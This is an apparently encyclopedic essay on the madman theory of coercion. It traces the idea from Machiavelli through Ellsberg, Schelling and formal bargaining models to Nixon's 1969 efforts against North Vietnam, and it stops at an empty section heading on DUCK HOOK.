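# The madman theory and reputations for accepting catastrophe

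## What the madman theory claims

According to the madman theory, a leader whom opposing states believe to be irrational, or indifferent to disaster, can extract concessions that a sober leader could not. The name comes from Richard Nixon, US president from 1969 to 1974, who hoped to frighten North Vietnam into a peace settlement. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus (2019) names Nixon and "early rationalist scholars" as the theory's promoters. The scholars were American strategists who studied nuclear threats in the late 1950s and 1960s. "Promoters" overstates their role, since they analysed the idea without recommending it.

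The theory depends on a reputation for madness, meaning others' belief that a leader's aims or ways of deciding depart from the normal in a way that makes force more likely. The belief may be false, but McManus points out in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019) that opponents act on what they think is true. A successful pretence should therefore draw the same reaction as real madness.

### Threats that are hard to believe

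Nuclear weapons worsened the old problem of making threats credible. A government that launches a nuclear attack on another nuclear power can expect ruin in return, so its threat to do so over anything short of national survival sounds like a bluff. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt the United States would launch its missiles to defend France.

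Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a reprint of a 1959 lecture, models a threat as a table of payoffs. The target can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept the answer or punish the target. Punishment usually harms the threatener too. A threatener who weighs that harm will therefore often prefer to let resistance pass, and a target who sees this has little reason to comply. Such a threatener lacks credibility, which is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry out the threat if the target refuses. Because credibility depends on what the target believes, it can rise or fall while the threatener's weapons stay the same.

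The game of chicken is a simple example of the difficulty. Two drivers race towards each other. If one swerves, that driver loses face, and if neither swerves, both die. Each driver would most like the other to swerve, but would rather swerve alone than crash. A driver who shouts "I will not swerve" has little credibility, because both drivers know that at the last moment swerving will still be better than dying. New Statesman describes two ways to win, which are to pretend to be drunk or to throw the steering wheel out of the window. Throwing away the wheel makes swerving impossible, so it works even for a driver everyone knows is sane. A driver who pretends to be drunk can still swerve, but the pretence changes what the opponent believes about that driver. Only pretending to be drunk is a madman tactic in the strict sense, though discussions of the theory often fail to distinguish the two.

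Brinkmanship, by contrast, means pressing an opponent by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. In chicken, a driver might accelerate on a wet road. Nobody has chosen to crash, but every second makes a fatal skid more likely, and the driver less willing to bear that risk gives way. In History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, the historian Jeffrey Kimball quotes the journalist Michael Kinsley, a former student of Schelling's, who argues that nobody believes a threat to choose death for both sides, but a threat to run a 60 percent chance of it might be believable. A sane leader can do this, though seeming a little mad helps because it suggests a greater appetite for risk.

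The difficulty of making a threat work also depends on what it has to accomplish. Deterrence uses a threat to stop an opponent from starting something. Compellence, a term Schelling introduced, uses a threat to make an opponent do something or stop something already under way. Suppose one car in the game is already standing across the road. Its driver only has to stay put, and the approaching driver decides whether to collide. A driver who wants to clear the road has the harder job of going so fast that only the other driver can prevent a crash. Compellence also needs a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can put off complying forever, and a stated limit, because an opponent told to "go back" needs to know how far. Often the threatener has to start inflicting harm before the opponent believes the threat. Nixon was attempting compellence, the harder of the two, because he wanted North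 Vietnam to stop fighting on terms he could accept.

A threat also contains an assurance, which is a promise, usually unspoken, not to punish a target that complies. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, wrote that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it carries an implicit promise of "nondestruction" in return for compliance. In chicken, a driver gains nothing by swerving if the other driver seems likely to turn round and ram the car anyway. Assurance is fairly easy in deterrence, because each day without an attack confirms it. In compellence, the target has to believe before complying that the threatener will not make further demands once the first is met. The inability to make that promise believable is called the commitment problem.

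A threat works only if the target expects to fare worse by refusing than by yielding. This creates a problem for the madman theory, because the apparent madness that makes a threat more credible can also make the target doubt that yielding will spare it. The effect depends largely on what sort of madness the target thinks it is facing.

### From Machiavelli to the nuclear strategists

Histories of the idea usually begin with Niccolò Machiavelli, who in 1517 headed a chapter of *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius* with the remark that it is at times "a very wise thing to simulate madness". His example is Junius Brutus, who played the fool under the kings of Rome so that he would seem harmless. Brutus did this to protect his life and property and also, Machiavelli thought, to escape notice until he could bring the monarchy down. Machiavelli advised people too weak to make open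 war on a prince to befriend him and share his pleasures. This has little in common with the madman theory beyond the pretence, because a leader following the theory needs to look dangerous.

Kimball finds a better precedent in a Hittite king of the second millennium BCE, who warned a hostage-taker, "I will come and destroy you along with your land." The threat is more ruthless than mad, but Kimball includes threats of excessive force in the theory, along with uncertainty. In his account, rulers invented the strategy long before academics described it.

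Ellsberg gave the fullest early description of the theory. He was then a young researcher at Harvard, and later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. In March 1959, while the Soviet Union was putting pressure on West Berlin, he gave a series of public lectures in Boston called "The Art of Coercion". The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin* reported his view that each side had to try to threaten the other into a corner without committing itself to armed conflict. In the lecture on blackmail, he listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, stake something they will lose if they back down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. His example of the last was Hitler, though he added that Hitler actually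 was irrational.

"The Political Uses of Madness", which Ellsberg delivered on March 26, took up that fourth method. He imagined a "blackmailer", a leader who backs a demand on another state with a threat of war. He argued that when war would badly hurt both states, the blackmailer does better by being "convincingly mad". McManus recounts that Ellsberg distinguished two ways of being convincingly mad.

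One is unpredictability, meaning that the leader does not decide by weighing consequences and so might do anything. Ellsberg's victim thinks that the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". If war would be more than a hundred times as bad for the victim as conceding, even a one percent chance of war is worse than conceding. This calculation assumes that conceding removes the one percent chance, but a leader who might do anything might also attack a state that has just complied.

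The other kind is extreme preferences. A leader with extreme preferences calculates well but cares unusually little about losses, or unusually much about winning. Ellsberg called such a blackmailer "perfectly predictable, consistent, rational", given payoffs that the opponent would not have expected. In the game of chicken, the unpredictable driver is drunk, while the driver with extreme preferences is sober, steers well and would really rather die than lose face. McManus notes that game theorists would not call the second driver irrational. Most people, though, would call a leader mad for considering hundreds of thousands of war deaths a minor loss.

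Extreme preferences make assurance easier, at least in principle, because a leader who wants one particular thing may stop after getting it, but this depends on what the leader wants. McManus (2025), in *The Limits of the Madman Theory*, gives the example of Saddam Hussein, whose ambitions for conquest seemed so large that no promise of peace was credible.

Schelling, who cited Ellsberg's lectures in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued more generally that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities" in certain conflicts. He also argued that irrationality has no single scale running from complete reason to none. A government may have inconsistent values, calculate badly, fail to receive messages, or consist of people who cannot agree, and these failings have different effects. Schelling's example of a leader whom threats could not reach was Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime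 minister of the early 1950s. British and American diplomats tried to explain to him what his obstinacy would do to his country, but they could not tell whether he even took in what they were saying. Being unresponsive to threats protects a leader from coercion, but it does not by itself make the leader's own threats more believable, which is the effect the madman theory depends on.

Schelling illustrated that effect with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives and walks unmolested past the London police. The chemist keeps nitroglycerin in his jacket and a hand on the detonator. He explains that he is protected by the police's belief that he would use the explosives, not by the explosives alone. Schelling took the point seriously but doubted that it was much use to Washington. A government that has to appear responsible,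 he wrote, can hardly keep up an appearance of impetuosity forever, and for 50 billion dollars a year of defence spending Americans ought to get something "a little less idiosyncratic". "We have not the character of fanatics", he added, and would have to "substitute brains and skill for obstinacy or insanity". He did allow that such displays can work. He thought President Kennedy's promise during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 of a "full retaliatory response" to any missile from Cuba was out of keeping with Kennedy's own policy of measured force, yet not entirely incredible.

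Herman Kahn, a strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, took such arguments to a wider public. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) sold 30,000 copies, according to Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn*. Kahn concluded, in words that McManus quotes, that a state facing a nuclear-armed leader who appears "stark, staring mad" must yield or "accept the possibility of being annihilated". This assumes that yielding brings safety. In *On Escalation* (1965), he described escalation as a "competition in risk-taking", which The New York Review of Books likened to the game of chicken.

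Neither Ellsberg nor Schelling recommended the strategy. Kimball found no advocates of it in the late 1950s among the strategists around Harvard and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. Henry Kissinger, later Nixon's national security adviser, criticized deliberate ambiguity in those years because he thought it might persuade an enemy that the United States would not resist at all. According to Kimball, Kissinger came to support the strategy while serving under Nixon.

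Ellsberg's disclaimer was the most emphatic. In his 2017 memoir he wrote that he had never thought the approach would appeal to an American leader or be "remotely advisable under any circumstances", and he told McManus by email that he had meant it as a warning about how adversaries might behave. He made both statements more than half a century after the lecture, when he had long since turned against American nuclear policy. But the lecture's subject supports his account, since it dealt with Hitler's use of perceived irrationality, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *"Madman Theory" in War* (2026).

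### Nixon's phrase

The name "madman theory" comes from one paragraph in *The Ends of Power*, the 1978 memoir of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. Haldeman writes that Nixon told him in 1968, "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob." Nixon said he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he "might do anything to stop the war". His aides would let slip that he was obsessed with Communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had "his hand on the nuclear button". He predicted that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would then be in Paris within two days, "begging for peace".

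Those few lines contain both of Ellsberg's kinds of madness. The president is unpredictable because he might do anything, and his preferences are extreme because he is obsessed with Communism. Nixon seems not to have distinguished the two. There is no sign that he got the idea from the theorists, and Ellsberg did not believe that his own arguments had influenced Nixon. Kimball traces the idea to Nixon's years as vice president under Dwight Eisenhower, whose administration deliberately left its nuclear intentions uncertain. He also traces it to Nixon's admiration for the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, whose reputation for rashness, Nixon said, "scared the hell out of people".

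Haldeman was not a neutral witness. He was in a California prison camp for perjury in the Watergate cover-up when the book came out. According to Time's *New Watergate tales from Nixon's top aide provoke heated denials*, he had set out to write a memoir friendly to Nixon, but decided to turn it into an exposé after watching Nixon suggest in televised interviews that firing Haldeman sooner might have saved the presidency. A freelance writer, Joseph DiMona, did the rough drafting. Haldeman predicted that the phrase would delight "Nixon-haters everywhere", and few scholars paid it much attention at first, as the historian Zachary Jacobson recounts in History News Network's *The "Madman Theory" Was Quintessential Nixon* (2023). The exact wording comes from the memory of an angry man, written down with a co-author about ten years later. There is better evidence that Nixon put the idea into practice,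 including records of a secret nuclear alert in October 1969.

According to Haldeman, Nixon expected the Communists to believe any threat of force he made "because it's Nixon". This raises three empirical questions. The first is whether a leader can acquire such a reputation at all, when opponents have every reason to suspect an act. The second is whether the reputation wins concessions from opponents who do believe in it, since they may also conclude that giving way will not make them safe. The third is what disadvantages it brings. Schelling had already identified one possible disadvantage in 1966, which is that an enemy convinced an attack is coming anyway has a stronger incentive to strike first.

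## What bargaining models say about threats from irrational leaders

Ellsberg argued that a blackmailer can gain from seeming convincingly mad, but he considered only the victim's danger in refusing. A short calculation that also includes the danger of being attacked after complying shows when a reputation for madness strengthens a threat and when it undermines one.

### The condition for a threat to work

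Suppose the target would lose 40 by conceding and 100 in a war, in units that combine lives, territory and prestige. Let p be the target's estimate of the probability that the threatener attacks after a refusal. The expected loss from refusing is then 100p. If the target is sure that conceding brings peace, it concedes when 100p exceeds 40, or when p exceeds 0.4.

Now let q be the chance of an attack after compliance, and suppose that a target which complies and suffers an attack anyway loses 100 in all. Complying costs 40 with probability 1 − q and 100 with probability q, which averages out at 40 + 60q. The target concedes only if

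p > 0.4 + 0.6q

| Chance of attack after refusal (p) | Chance of attack after compliance (q) | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of complying | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 30 | 40 | Refuses |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 40 | Concedes |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 | 64 | Refuses |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 94 | Refuses |

A leader who would attack half the time after a refusal, and never after compliance, gets the concession. A leader who would attack 60% of the time after a refusal and 40% of the time after compliance is more frightening but does not get it, because complying reduces the risk of attack by only 20 percentage points, which is too little to justify the concession.

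If madness makes an attack equally likely whatever the target does, p equals q and the condition reduces to p > 1. A probability cannot exceed one, so no degree of this madness makes the threat work. The target may well be attacked, but if it refuses, it at least keeps what the leader demanded.

The size of the demand also matters. Ellsberg's one percent threat concerned concessions that were tiny compared with the losses from war. If the target loses 0.5 by conceding and 100 in a war, a one percent chance of war after refusal is enough to win the concession, as long as complying cuts that chance to about half a percent or less. A leader who seems mad therefore does best with small demands backed by enormous weapons, though the target must still believe that complying will make it noticeably safer.

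### The threat that leaves something to chance

Brinkmanship lets a sane threatener raise p without pretending to be mad. In *The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explained where the uncontrolled risk comes from.

Schelling compared two ways for Washington to suggest that it "may" fight over a neutral country. It could announce that it might or might not retaliate against an invasion, depending on what suited it at the time. Moscow would probably take this for a bluff. Or it could get its troops so entangled in or near the country that it was itself unsure whether it could stay out of a fight. Moscow would then face a real danger, whatever it believed about American intentions. Schelling concluded that it makes sense to keep an enemy guessing as long as the uncertainty is not about one's own motives,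 and the outcome depends partly on events "manifestly somewhat beyond our comprehension and control".

Schelling argued that an ordinary government can enter a major war somewhat inadvertently. Its leaders may act on a false alarm, or two governments may misjudge each other's commitments until neither can retreat. Even calm and responsible leaders make up what he called an imperfect decision system, because a choice made quickly in a crisis can depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished and how forcefully one adviser speaks. Officers with delegated authority may not decide as the president would have. Secrecy also limits how far a government can prepare, so none has a firm plan for every contingency.

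Suppose a sane threatener gains 40 if the target concedes and loses 100 in a war. Once the target has refused, the threatener will never choose war, because it loses nothing by dropping the matter. But it may willingly enter a crisis that carries a 50 percent chance of war if the target holds out. Its expected gain from doing so is positive if it thinks the target is at least 56 percent likely to concede. The tactic fails if the threatener can cancel the risk at the last moment, because a target that knows this will wait.

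Such a threat also carries a fairly good assurance, because the danger comes from the confrontation. A target that ends the confrontation removes most of the danger, so q stays low. By contrast, a mad leader is the source of the danger and is still in office after the target complies.

Governments rarely describe their policy in these terms, because none wants to advertise that it is prone to error or that it joined a limited war partly because the war might spread. Schelling thought the idea important even for governments that never use it knowingly, since an enemy may use it against them, and their own deployments may frighten opponents for reasons the governments have not noticed.

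### When fear of madness leads to a first strike

The calculation with p and q gives the target two options, but in a crisis the target may have a third, which is to attack first. Schelling illustrated this in his next chapter with a householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

In Schelling's numerical version, each side receives 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A side that achieves surprise receives 0.5, and its victim receives −0.5. Two sane and well-informed governments would leave each other alone. Schelling then gave each side a known probability of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, preferences other than those assumed, or accident. If that probability is 0.2 for both sides, holding back is still worth 0.64 to each and attacking only 0.4,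 so neither deliberately attacks. If it is 0.8 for both, both attack. If it is 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, the saner side strikes in self-defence, and the less sane side, foreseeing this, strikes as well.

Schelling found a threshold, although he had expected mutual fear to work as a multiplier, with each side's worry adding to the other's. Peace survives while each side's chance of attacking irrationally stays below 1 minus the value of a successful surprise attack, which here is 0.5. Above that level, both attack. If a successful surprise were worth 0.9 and its victim lost as much, the threshold would fall to 0.1. A reputation for madness might therefore do no visible harm for years, then cause a war after a small change in weapons made striking first more attractive.

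He also found that when one side is rather likely to attack irrationally, both may be better off if the saner side cannot achieve surprise. The saner side then has less reason to strike first, and the other side knows it.

### Why sane leaders might imitate crazy ones

This section has so far taken the target's beliefs as given, but economists have also studied how a sane player can shape those beliefs by behaving as a crazy one would. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, published the classic models, in which a chain store faces a new competitor in one town after another. A price war in any single town costs the store more than sharing the market there. In the last town, a sane store would share, because it has no later competitors to deter. The last competitor knows this, so fighting in the town before would not deter it. The same reasoning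 applies to each earlier town, so a store that everyone knows to be sane never fights.

This changes if competitors think there is even a small chance that the store enjoys price wars. A sane store then has reason to fight early challengers, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is sane. Suppose a competitor stays out only if it expects at least an even chance of a price war. In Kreps and Wilson's version, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the store enjoys price wars then keeps every competitor out until only nine towns remain. The store profits from its reputation and hardly ever has to fight. But it faces many opponents in turn, each of which sees what happened to the others, and it knows that they are sane.

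In a 2000 model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, two bargainers divide a fixed sum, and each is unsure whether the other is a stubborn type who will always insist on a set share. A rational bargainer who shows any willingness to compromise can no longer benefit from the other's doubt, so both may imitate the stubborn type and wait, which wastes part of the sum.

*War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) applies this reasoning to war. In its introductory example, Country A chooses between attack and peace. If A attacks, Country B either surrenders or retaliates. If B retaliates, A then either accepts an armistice or escalates to total war. A sane A would accept the armistice. B knows this and would retaliate, so a sane A would not attack.

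Now suppose B thinks there is a 1 percent chance that A is crazy, meaning that A always attacks and always answers retaliation with total war. Total war is worth 0 to B, surrender is worth 1, and an armistice is worth 1.1 if A is the stronger country. Since retaliation could then gain B only 0.1 and might bring total war, B should retaliate only if it is at least 91 percent sure that A is sane.

A sane A will then sometimes attack. If it never did, B would conclude that any attacker was crazy and surrender at once, which would tempt a sane A to attack. If it always did, B would learn nothing from an attack, would remain 99 percent sure that A was sane, and would retaliate. In the only equilibrium, a sane A attacks about 10 percent of the time. An attack then leaves B 91 percent sure that A is sane, which makes B indifferent between surrendering and retaliating, and B retaliates about nine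 times in ten. A 1 percent chance that A is crazy therefore produces roughly a 10 percent chance of war, and in about nine of every ten such wars both leaders are sane.

In the full model either country may be crazy, and B can make an offer after being attacked. Acharya and Grillo identify two opposing motives. The reputation motive leads a country to act crazy to get a better settlement, but only some of the time, because the act stops being convincing if sane leaders do it too often. The defence motive leads a country to concede less often, so that its opponent gains less from acting crazy.

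When both countries are very probably sane, these motives cancel out. The attacker does exactly as well on average as it would have by keeping the peace, while the country it attacks is worse off. In this model, a leader known for sobriety gains nothing by pretending to be crazy. Pretending helps only a leader whom the opponent already thinks fairly likely to be crazy, because that leader no longer has to pretend only some of the time. Even then, the benefit disappears if the opponent is also likely to be crazy.

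Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, model real toughness. Bargainers' feelings about conflict can differ from their material interests, and those who do better materially leave more descendants. "Irrationally" tough bargainers reject low offers even when fighting would leave them worse off. This gets them better bargains, so evolution can favour them, but it also leads them into more wasteful conflict.

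Both models therefore support part of the madman theory, because real or apparent irrationality can improve the terms a bargainer gets. In both, war is also more likely than it would be among bargainers who knew each other to be sane and driven by material interest. In Acharya and Grillo's model, the extra wars happen because the target cannot be sure whether a leader is mad or pretending. If the target always gave in to apparent madness, many sane leaders would pretend to be mad, so it has to resist some of the time, and it sometimes resists a leader who really is mad.

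### The commitment problem

Acharya and Grillo's game ends when A accepts an offer. Their crazy A is greedy, but B would rather meet its demand than fight, and A never makes another demand afterward, so q, in the terms used earlier, is zero by assumption. They point out that if the crazy A demanded more than B would concede to avoid a limited war, B would never meet the demand, and a sane A would have no reason to imitate the crazy one.

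No court can hold a threatening state to its promises. War harms both sides, so there should usually be some settlement that both prefer to fighting, but a settlement can change what one side is able to do next. Suppose the target hands over a fortified border province, and the threatener sincerely promises to ask for nothing else. Once the target has lost its forts, another war would do the threatener less harm, which gives it a new reason to break its promise. A target that foresees this may refuse a deal that would have suited both sides if the promise had been enforceable.

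Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, treat such shifts in power as an extreme case of a broader problem. Even when a concession leaves the balance of power unchanged, a target may doubt a promise of restraint simply because the threatener could easily make another demand.

The earlier arithmetic favoured the threatener because it assumed that a target attacked after complying loses no more than one attacked after refusing. If the target loses both the concession and a full war, its total loss is 140, and it complies only if p > 0.4 + q. With p at 0.95 and q at 0.5, the target's expected loss from refusing is 95. Its expected loss from complying was 70 under the original assumption but is now 90, so it still complies, though by a narrow margin. At a q of 0.6 it refuses. If the concession also weakens the target's defences, a later war does even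 more damage, and the threatener must offer a stronger assurance that it won't attack after the target complies.

Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, found that assurances matter only when war would result without them, either because power is shifting or because the sides place too little value on outcomes between victory and defeat. When a state can still attack after its demand has been met, peaceful coercion can be harder if the state would suffer less from war. The usual expectation is the opposite, because such a state makes more believable threats. The result is also directly relevant to leaders with extreme preferences, because a leader who hardly minds losses would suffer little from war.

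In Kydd and McManus's model, a leader can give a believable assurance in public because breaking it would bring a political penalty at home, called an audience cost. Cebul and colleagues object that other research has questioned whether audience costs work as signals, and that these costs at best link assurances to successful coercion indirectly. The objection is stronger for a leader who seems not to weigh consequences, since a penalty restrains only someone who takes it into account.

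Cebul and colleagues look instead to power and past conduct. Greater military power makes a threat more believable because the threatener is more likely to win, but it makes the assurance less believable for the same reason, so overall it could make the target either more or less likely to comply. A reputation for restraint, meaning a record of keeping agreements and not pressing compliant opponents for more, makes the assurance more believable without weakening the threat. Their example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who annexed no Austrian territory after defeating Austria, and whose treaties helped delay an alliance between France and Russia.

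A survey experiment in March 2018 tested the argument on 1,028 American adults. They read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The scenarios varied which country was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they found both China's threat and its assurance that it would demand nothing further credible. Chinese military superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, while keeping the Vietnam deal made the assurance more believable. The results fit the theory, but members of the public answering a questionnaire are a weak substitute for a government in a crisis.

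There are similar historical cases, all involving threats backed by force. Cebul and colleagues cite the argument that in 1950, after American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea, Mao Zedong concluded that war with the United States was coming whatever he did, and dismissed its promises of restraint. In 2002 and 2003 the George W. Bush administration demanded that Saddam Hussein give up forbidden weapons but would not promise that he could then stay in power. Muammar al-Qaddafi of Libya did get such an assurance before dismantling his nuclear programme, but the United States intervened militarily against him in 2011.

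Extreme behaviour may make a leader's assurances less credible even when the demand is modest. Max Abrahms, who studied why terrorists so seldom win concessions from governments, argued in 2013 that people infer extreme aims from extreme methods, so violence that strengthens a threat also weakens the promise to stop. Cebul and colleagues object that this rules out a threat becoming more credible without the assurance becoming less so. But if Abrahms is even partly right, a leader who acts mad to raise p should expect q to rise too.

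Targets may also refuse because they hope to deter later demands by looking tough, as Todd Sechser has argued. Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that the target expects further intolerable demands whatever it does and so gains nothing by giving in. A better assurance might persuade a target that fears further demands, but it would not move one that was resisting to impress other states.

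### Four kinds of perceived madness

McManus used this problem to separate the kinds of madness that should help a leader from those that should not. She kept Ellsberg's distinction between extreme preferences and unpredictability and added a second, between situational madness, which appears only on certain issues or in certain circumstances, and dispositional madness, which is part of the leader's character and affects everything.

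| Perceived madness | Chance of attack after refusal | Chance of attack after compliance | McManus's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences on one issue | High, at the limit certain | Low | Helpful |
| Unpredictability only when provoked | Raised but uncertain | Low | Potentially helpful |
| Extreme preferences on everything | High | High, through later disputes | Harmful |
| General unpredictability | Raised but uncertain | Raised, whatever the target does | Harmful |

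A leader with extreme preferences on one issue might accept any loss to regain a historic province but judge everything else as other leaders do. Refusing this leader's demand for the province makes war nearly certain. Conceding is fairly safe because the target has no reason to think the leader feels as strongly about anything else, so it need not fear setting a precedent. In the arithmetic above, p is close to 1 and q is close to 0, which is the best combination for a leader making a threat. An opponent that cares just as much about the province may still fight.

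A target that complies is also reasonably safe from a leader who loses control only when defied. McManus mainly has in mind anger, which can lead to an attack that no calculation would justify, and she notes that even occasional lapses are enough to affect bargaining. This kind of madness should work less well than extreme preferences on one issue, because the target does not know whether defiance will provoke an outburst. Some opponents who would yield if war were certain will risk a 30 percent chance of it. With the figures used earlier, a threat with a p of 0.3 would not win a concession worth 40, but it would win one worth 20.

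McManus calls leaders with extreme preferences about everything "classic megalomaniacs". Their threats are entirely believable, but the target must expect more threats to follow. Suppose the target would lose 40 by conceding to each demand and 100 by going to war, and is sure that refusal means war. It would rather concede twice than fight, but if it expects three demands, it would lose 120 by conceding to them all and does better to fight over the first. It has more reason to fight then if the leader would be stronger by the third demand. McManus acknowledges that a target may sometimes comply anyway to gain time.

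General unpredictability is worse for the threatener because the leader may attack because of a mood or a delusion, without provocation. The target's behaviour then has little influence on whether it is attacked, so p and q move closer together. The target also has an incentive to remove or cripple the leader while it can.

The prediction that general madness does harm depends on disputes coming one after another. If two states could settle every issue in a single bargain, a leader with extreme preferences about everything would have nothing left to demand. McManus thinks such a bargain is unrealistic. The assumption of repeated disputes is reasonable for neighbours and long-standing rivals, but less so where a leader has only one quarrel with a distant state or will soon leave office.

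### What the models cannot show

How a model defines madness largely determines its result. Acharya and Grillo's crazy leader always picks the more aggressive option but stops once given concessions, and Little and Zeitzoff's tough bargainer holds out for a better share. McManus observes that both models support the madman theory only under these narrow definitions and particular assumptions about how bargaining proceeds. Neither result extends to a leader who might attack even after receiving concessions. Her own typology simplifies differently, by assuming the opponent knows which type of leader it faces. But extreme preferences on one issue help a leader only if the opponent is sure they are limited to that issue, and a leader with unlimited aims has a strong incentive to present each demand as the last.

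Models of reputation also need an agreed starting point. In Acharya and Grillo's game, each side knows exactly how likely the other thinks it is to be crazy. Schelling saw that without such an assumption, a player has to estimate what the opponent believes, what the opponent believes the player believes, and so on, with each estimate based only on more guesses. He avoided this problem by making the basic chance of irrational attack public knowledge. Governments in a crisis have no such figure, and two of them may hold quite different views of the same leader.

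Most of these models also treat a state as one person with one set of aims, although Schelling's own account of how governments decide gives good reason to doubt that. An opponent may believe that a president is reckless but expect generals or ministers to prevent an attack, or it may trust the president and fear the generals.

The losses in the calculation, 40 for conceding and 100 for war, are invented. No one can measure how much a government valued a province or its own survival. Ellsberg acknowledged the same problem with his own payoff tables. He argued that because payoffs and risks are matters of subjective judgement, successful blackmail is "not within the scope of logic: it is an art". McManus left open how leaders acquire reputations for madness and whether deliberate attempts to build one succeed.

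## Nixon's attempt in 1969 and what the archives show

Nixon tried to build a reputation for madness in 1969, his first year as president, and historians can now use documents to follow the attempt almost week by week. Many of these come from the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified government records. Kimball and William Burr, an analyst at the institute, drew on them for their 2015 book *Nixon's Nuclear Specter*.

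### Pressing Hanoi through Moscow

As vice president, Nixon came to share Eisenhower's belief that a nuclear warning to China, passed through the Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru, had helped end the Korean War in 1953. Eisenhower repeated the story to President Lyndon Johnson in 1965, and State Department staff then searched their files for the warning. They found messages that a reader could have taken as a nuclear threat, but nothing so specific. According to his own notes, John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told Nehru only that the United States would probably step up its military effort and that the fighting might spread. The National Security Archive thinks Mao had much stronger reasons to settle than a nuclear warning.

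Nixon's aim in Vietnam was more limited than his threats implied. He wanted American and North Vietnamese troops to leave South Vietnam, and the government in Saigon to survive for a "decent interval" of perhaps two to five years afterwards. He and Kissinger hoped to frighten the Soviet Union, North Vietnam's patron, into pressing Hanoi to concede. A March 1969 policy paper, probably by Kissinger's aide Morton Halperin, proposed making Moscow worry that the Americans were "losing our patience and may get out of control". But even a thoroughly frightened Soviet leadership could not itself grant what Nixon wanted. It also had to be able and willing to get Hanoi to concede, a difficulty that the simple models leave out.

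Planning began on January 27, a week after the inauguration. Nixon, Kissinger, the defence secretary Melvin Laird and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met for lunch at the Pentagon and discussed military actions that might "jar" North Vietnam. Wheeler's planners then drew up a list of operations to carry out or feign. One was a "technical escalation", in which officials would hint at using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and send experts in those weapons to visit the Far East. Laird forwarded the list with a note saying he was more impressed by its disadvantages than its prospects.

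In May, Kissinger told Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that Nixon would accept any political system in South Vietnam as long as a "fairly reasonable interval" came first. This was a sensible way to assure Moscow that the American demand had a limit, but it made it harder to believe that Nixon would risk nuclear war over Vietnam. A leader with extreme preferences has to seem to care enormously about the outcome, and Kissinger had indicated that Nixon would settle for a delay.

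### The mining ruse and the November deadline

For his first elaborate pretence, Nixon took Kissinger's suggestion and ordered the navy to practise laying mines in the Philippines and the Gulf of Tonkin, so that North Vietnam would think he was about to close Haiphong, its main port. The plan, drawn up in April, was meant to produce a "state of indecision" in Hanoi. Aircraft from the carrier *Enterprise* flew practice runs in Subic Bay, and the navy shipped in 1,000 mines. Hanoi did not react as Nixon had hoped.

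Walter Pincus and Norman Paul, two investigators for a US Senate subcommittee, came across the exercise in August. A naval officer assured them that it was routine, but they remembered that Nixon had talked during his election campaign about mining Haiphong. They took their worries to Senator William Fulbright, who raised the danger of escalation with Laird. The ruse was evidently convincing enough to alarm people who saw it up close, though they were not its intended audience.

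There was also little sign that Moscow thought Nixon wild. In June, almost five months into his presidency, Kissinger (1969) told him in *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin* that the ambassador had praised the administration's "deliberateness and precision", the opposite of the reputation Nixon sought. Dobrynin had added that his government preferred careful planners because they were more predictable. He may have been flattering Kissinger, or encouraging the behaviour Moscow wanted.

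The White House also tried describing the president's character directly. Leonard Garment, a White House adviser who had been Nixon's law partner, visited Moscow that summer. In his 1997 memoir, Garment recalled that Kissinger had encouraged him to give Soviet officials the impression that Nixon was somewhat crazy, and that he had told them Nixon could become unpredictable and brutal under stress. This description resembles the leader in McManus's typology who loses control only when provoked, a kind of madness she considers potentially useful. Garment's story is good evidence that the White House wanted Soviet officials to believe this, but it doesn't show whether they did.

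On July 15, Nixon orally warned Jean Sainteny, a French intermediary with contacts in Hanoi, that he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force" if the Paris peace talks had produced no solution by November 1, the anniversary of Johnson's halt to the bombing of North Vietnam. This gave Nixon the deadline that Schelling thought compellence needed, but if he let it pass without acting, he would show the people he had warned that he was bluffing.

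### Why Nixon dropped DUCK HOOK

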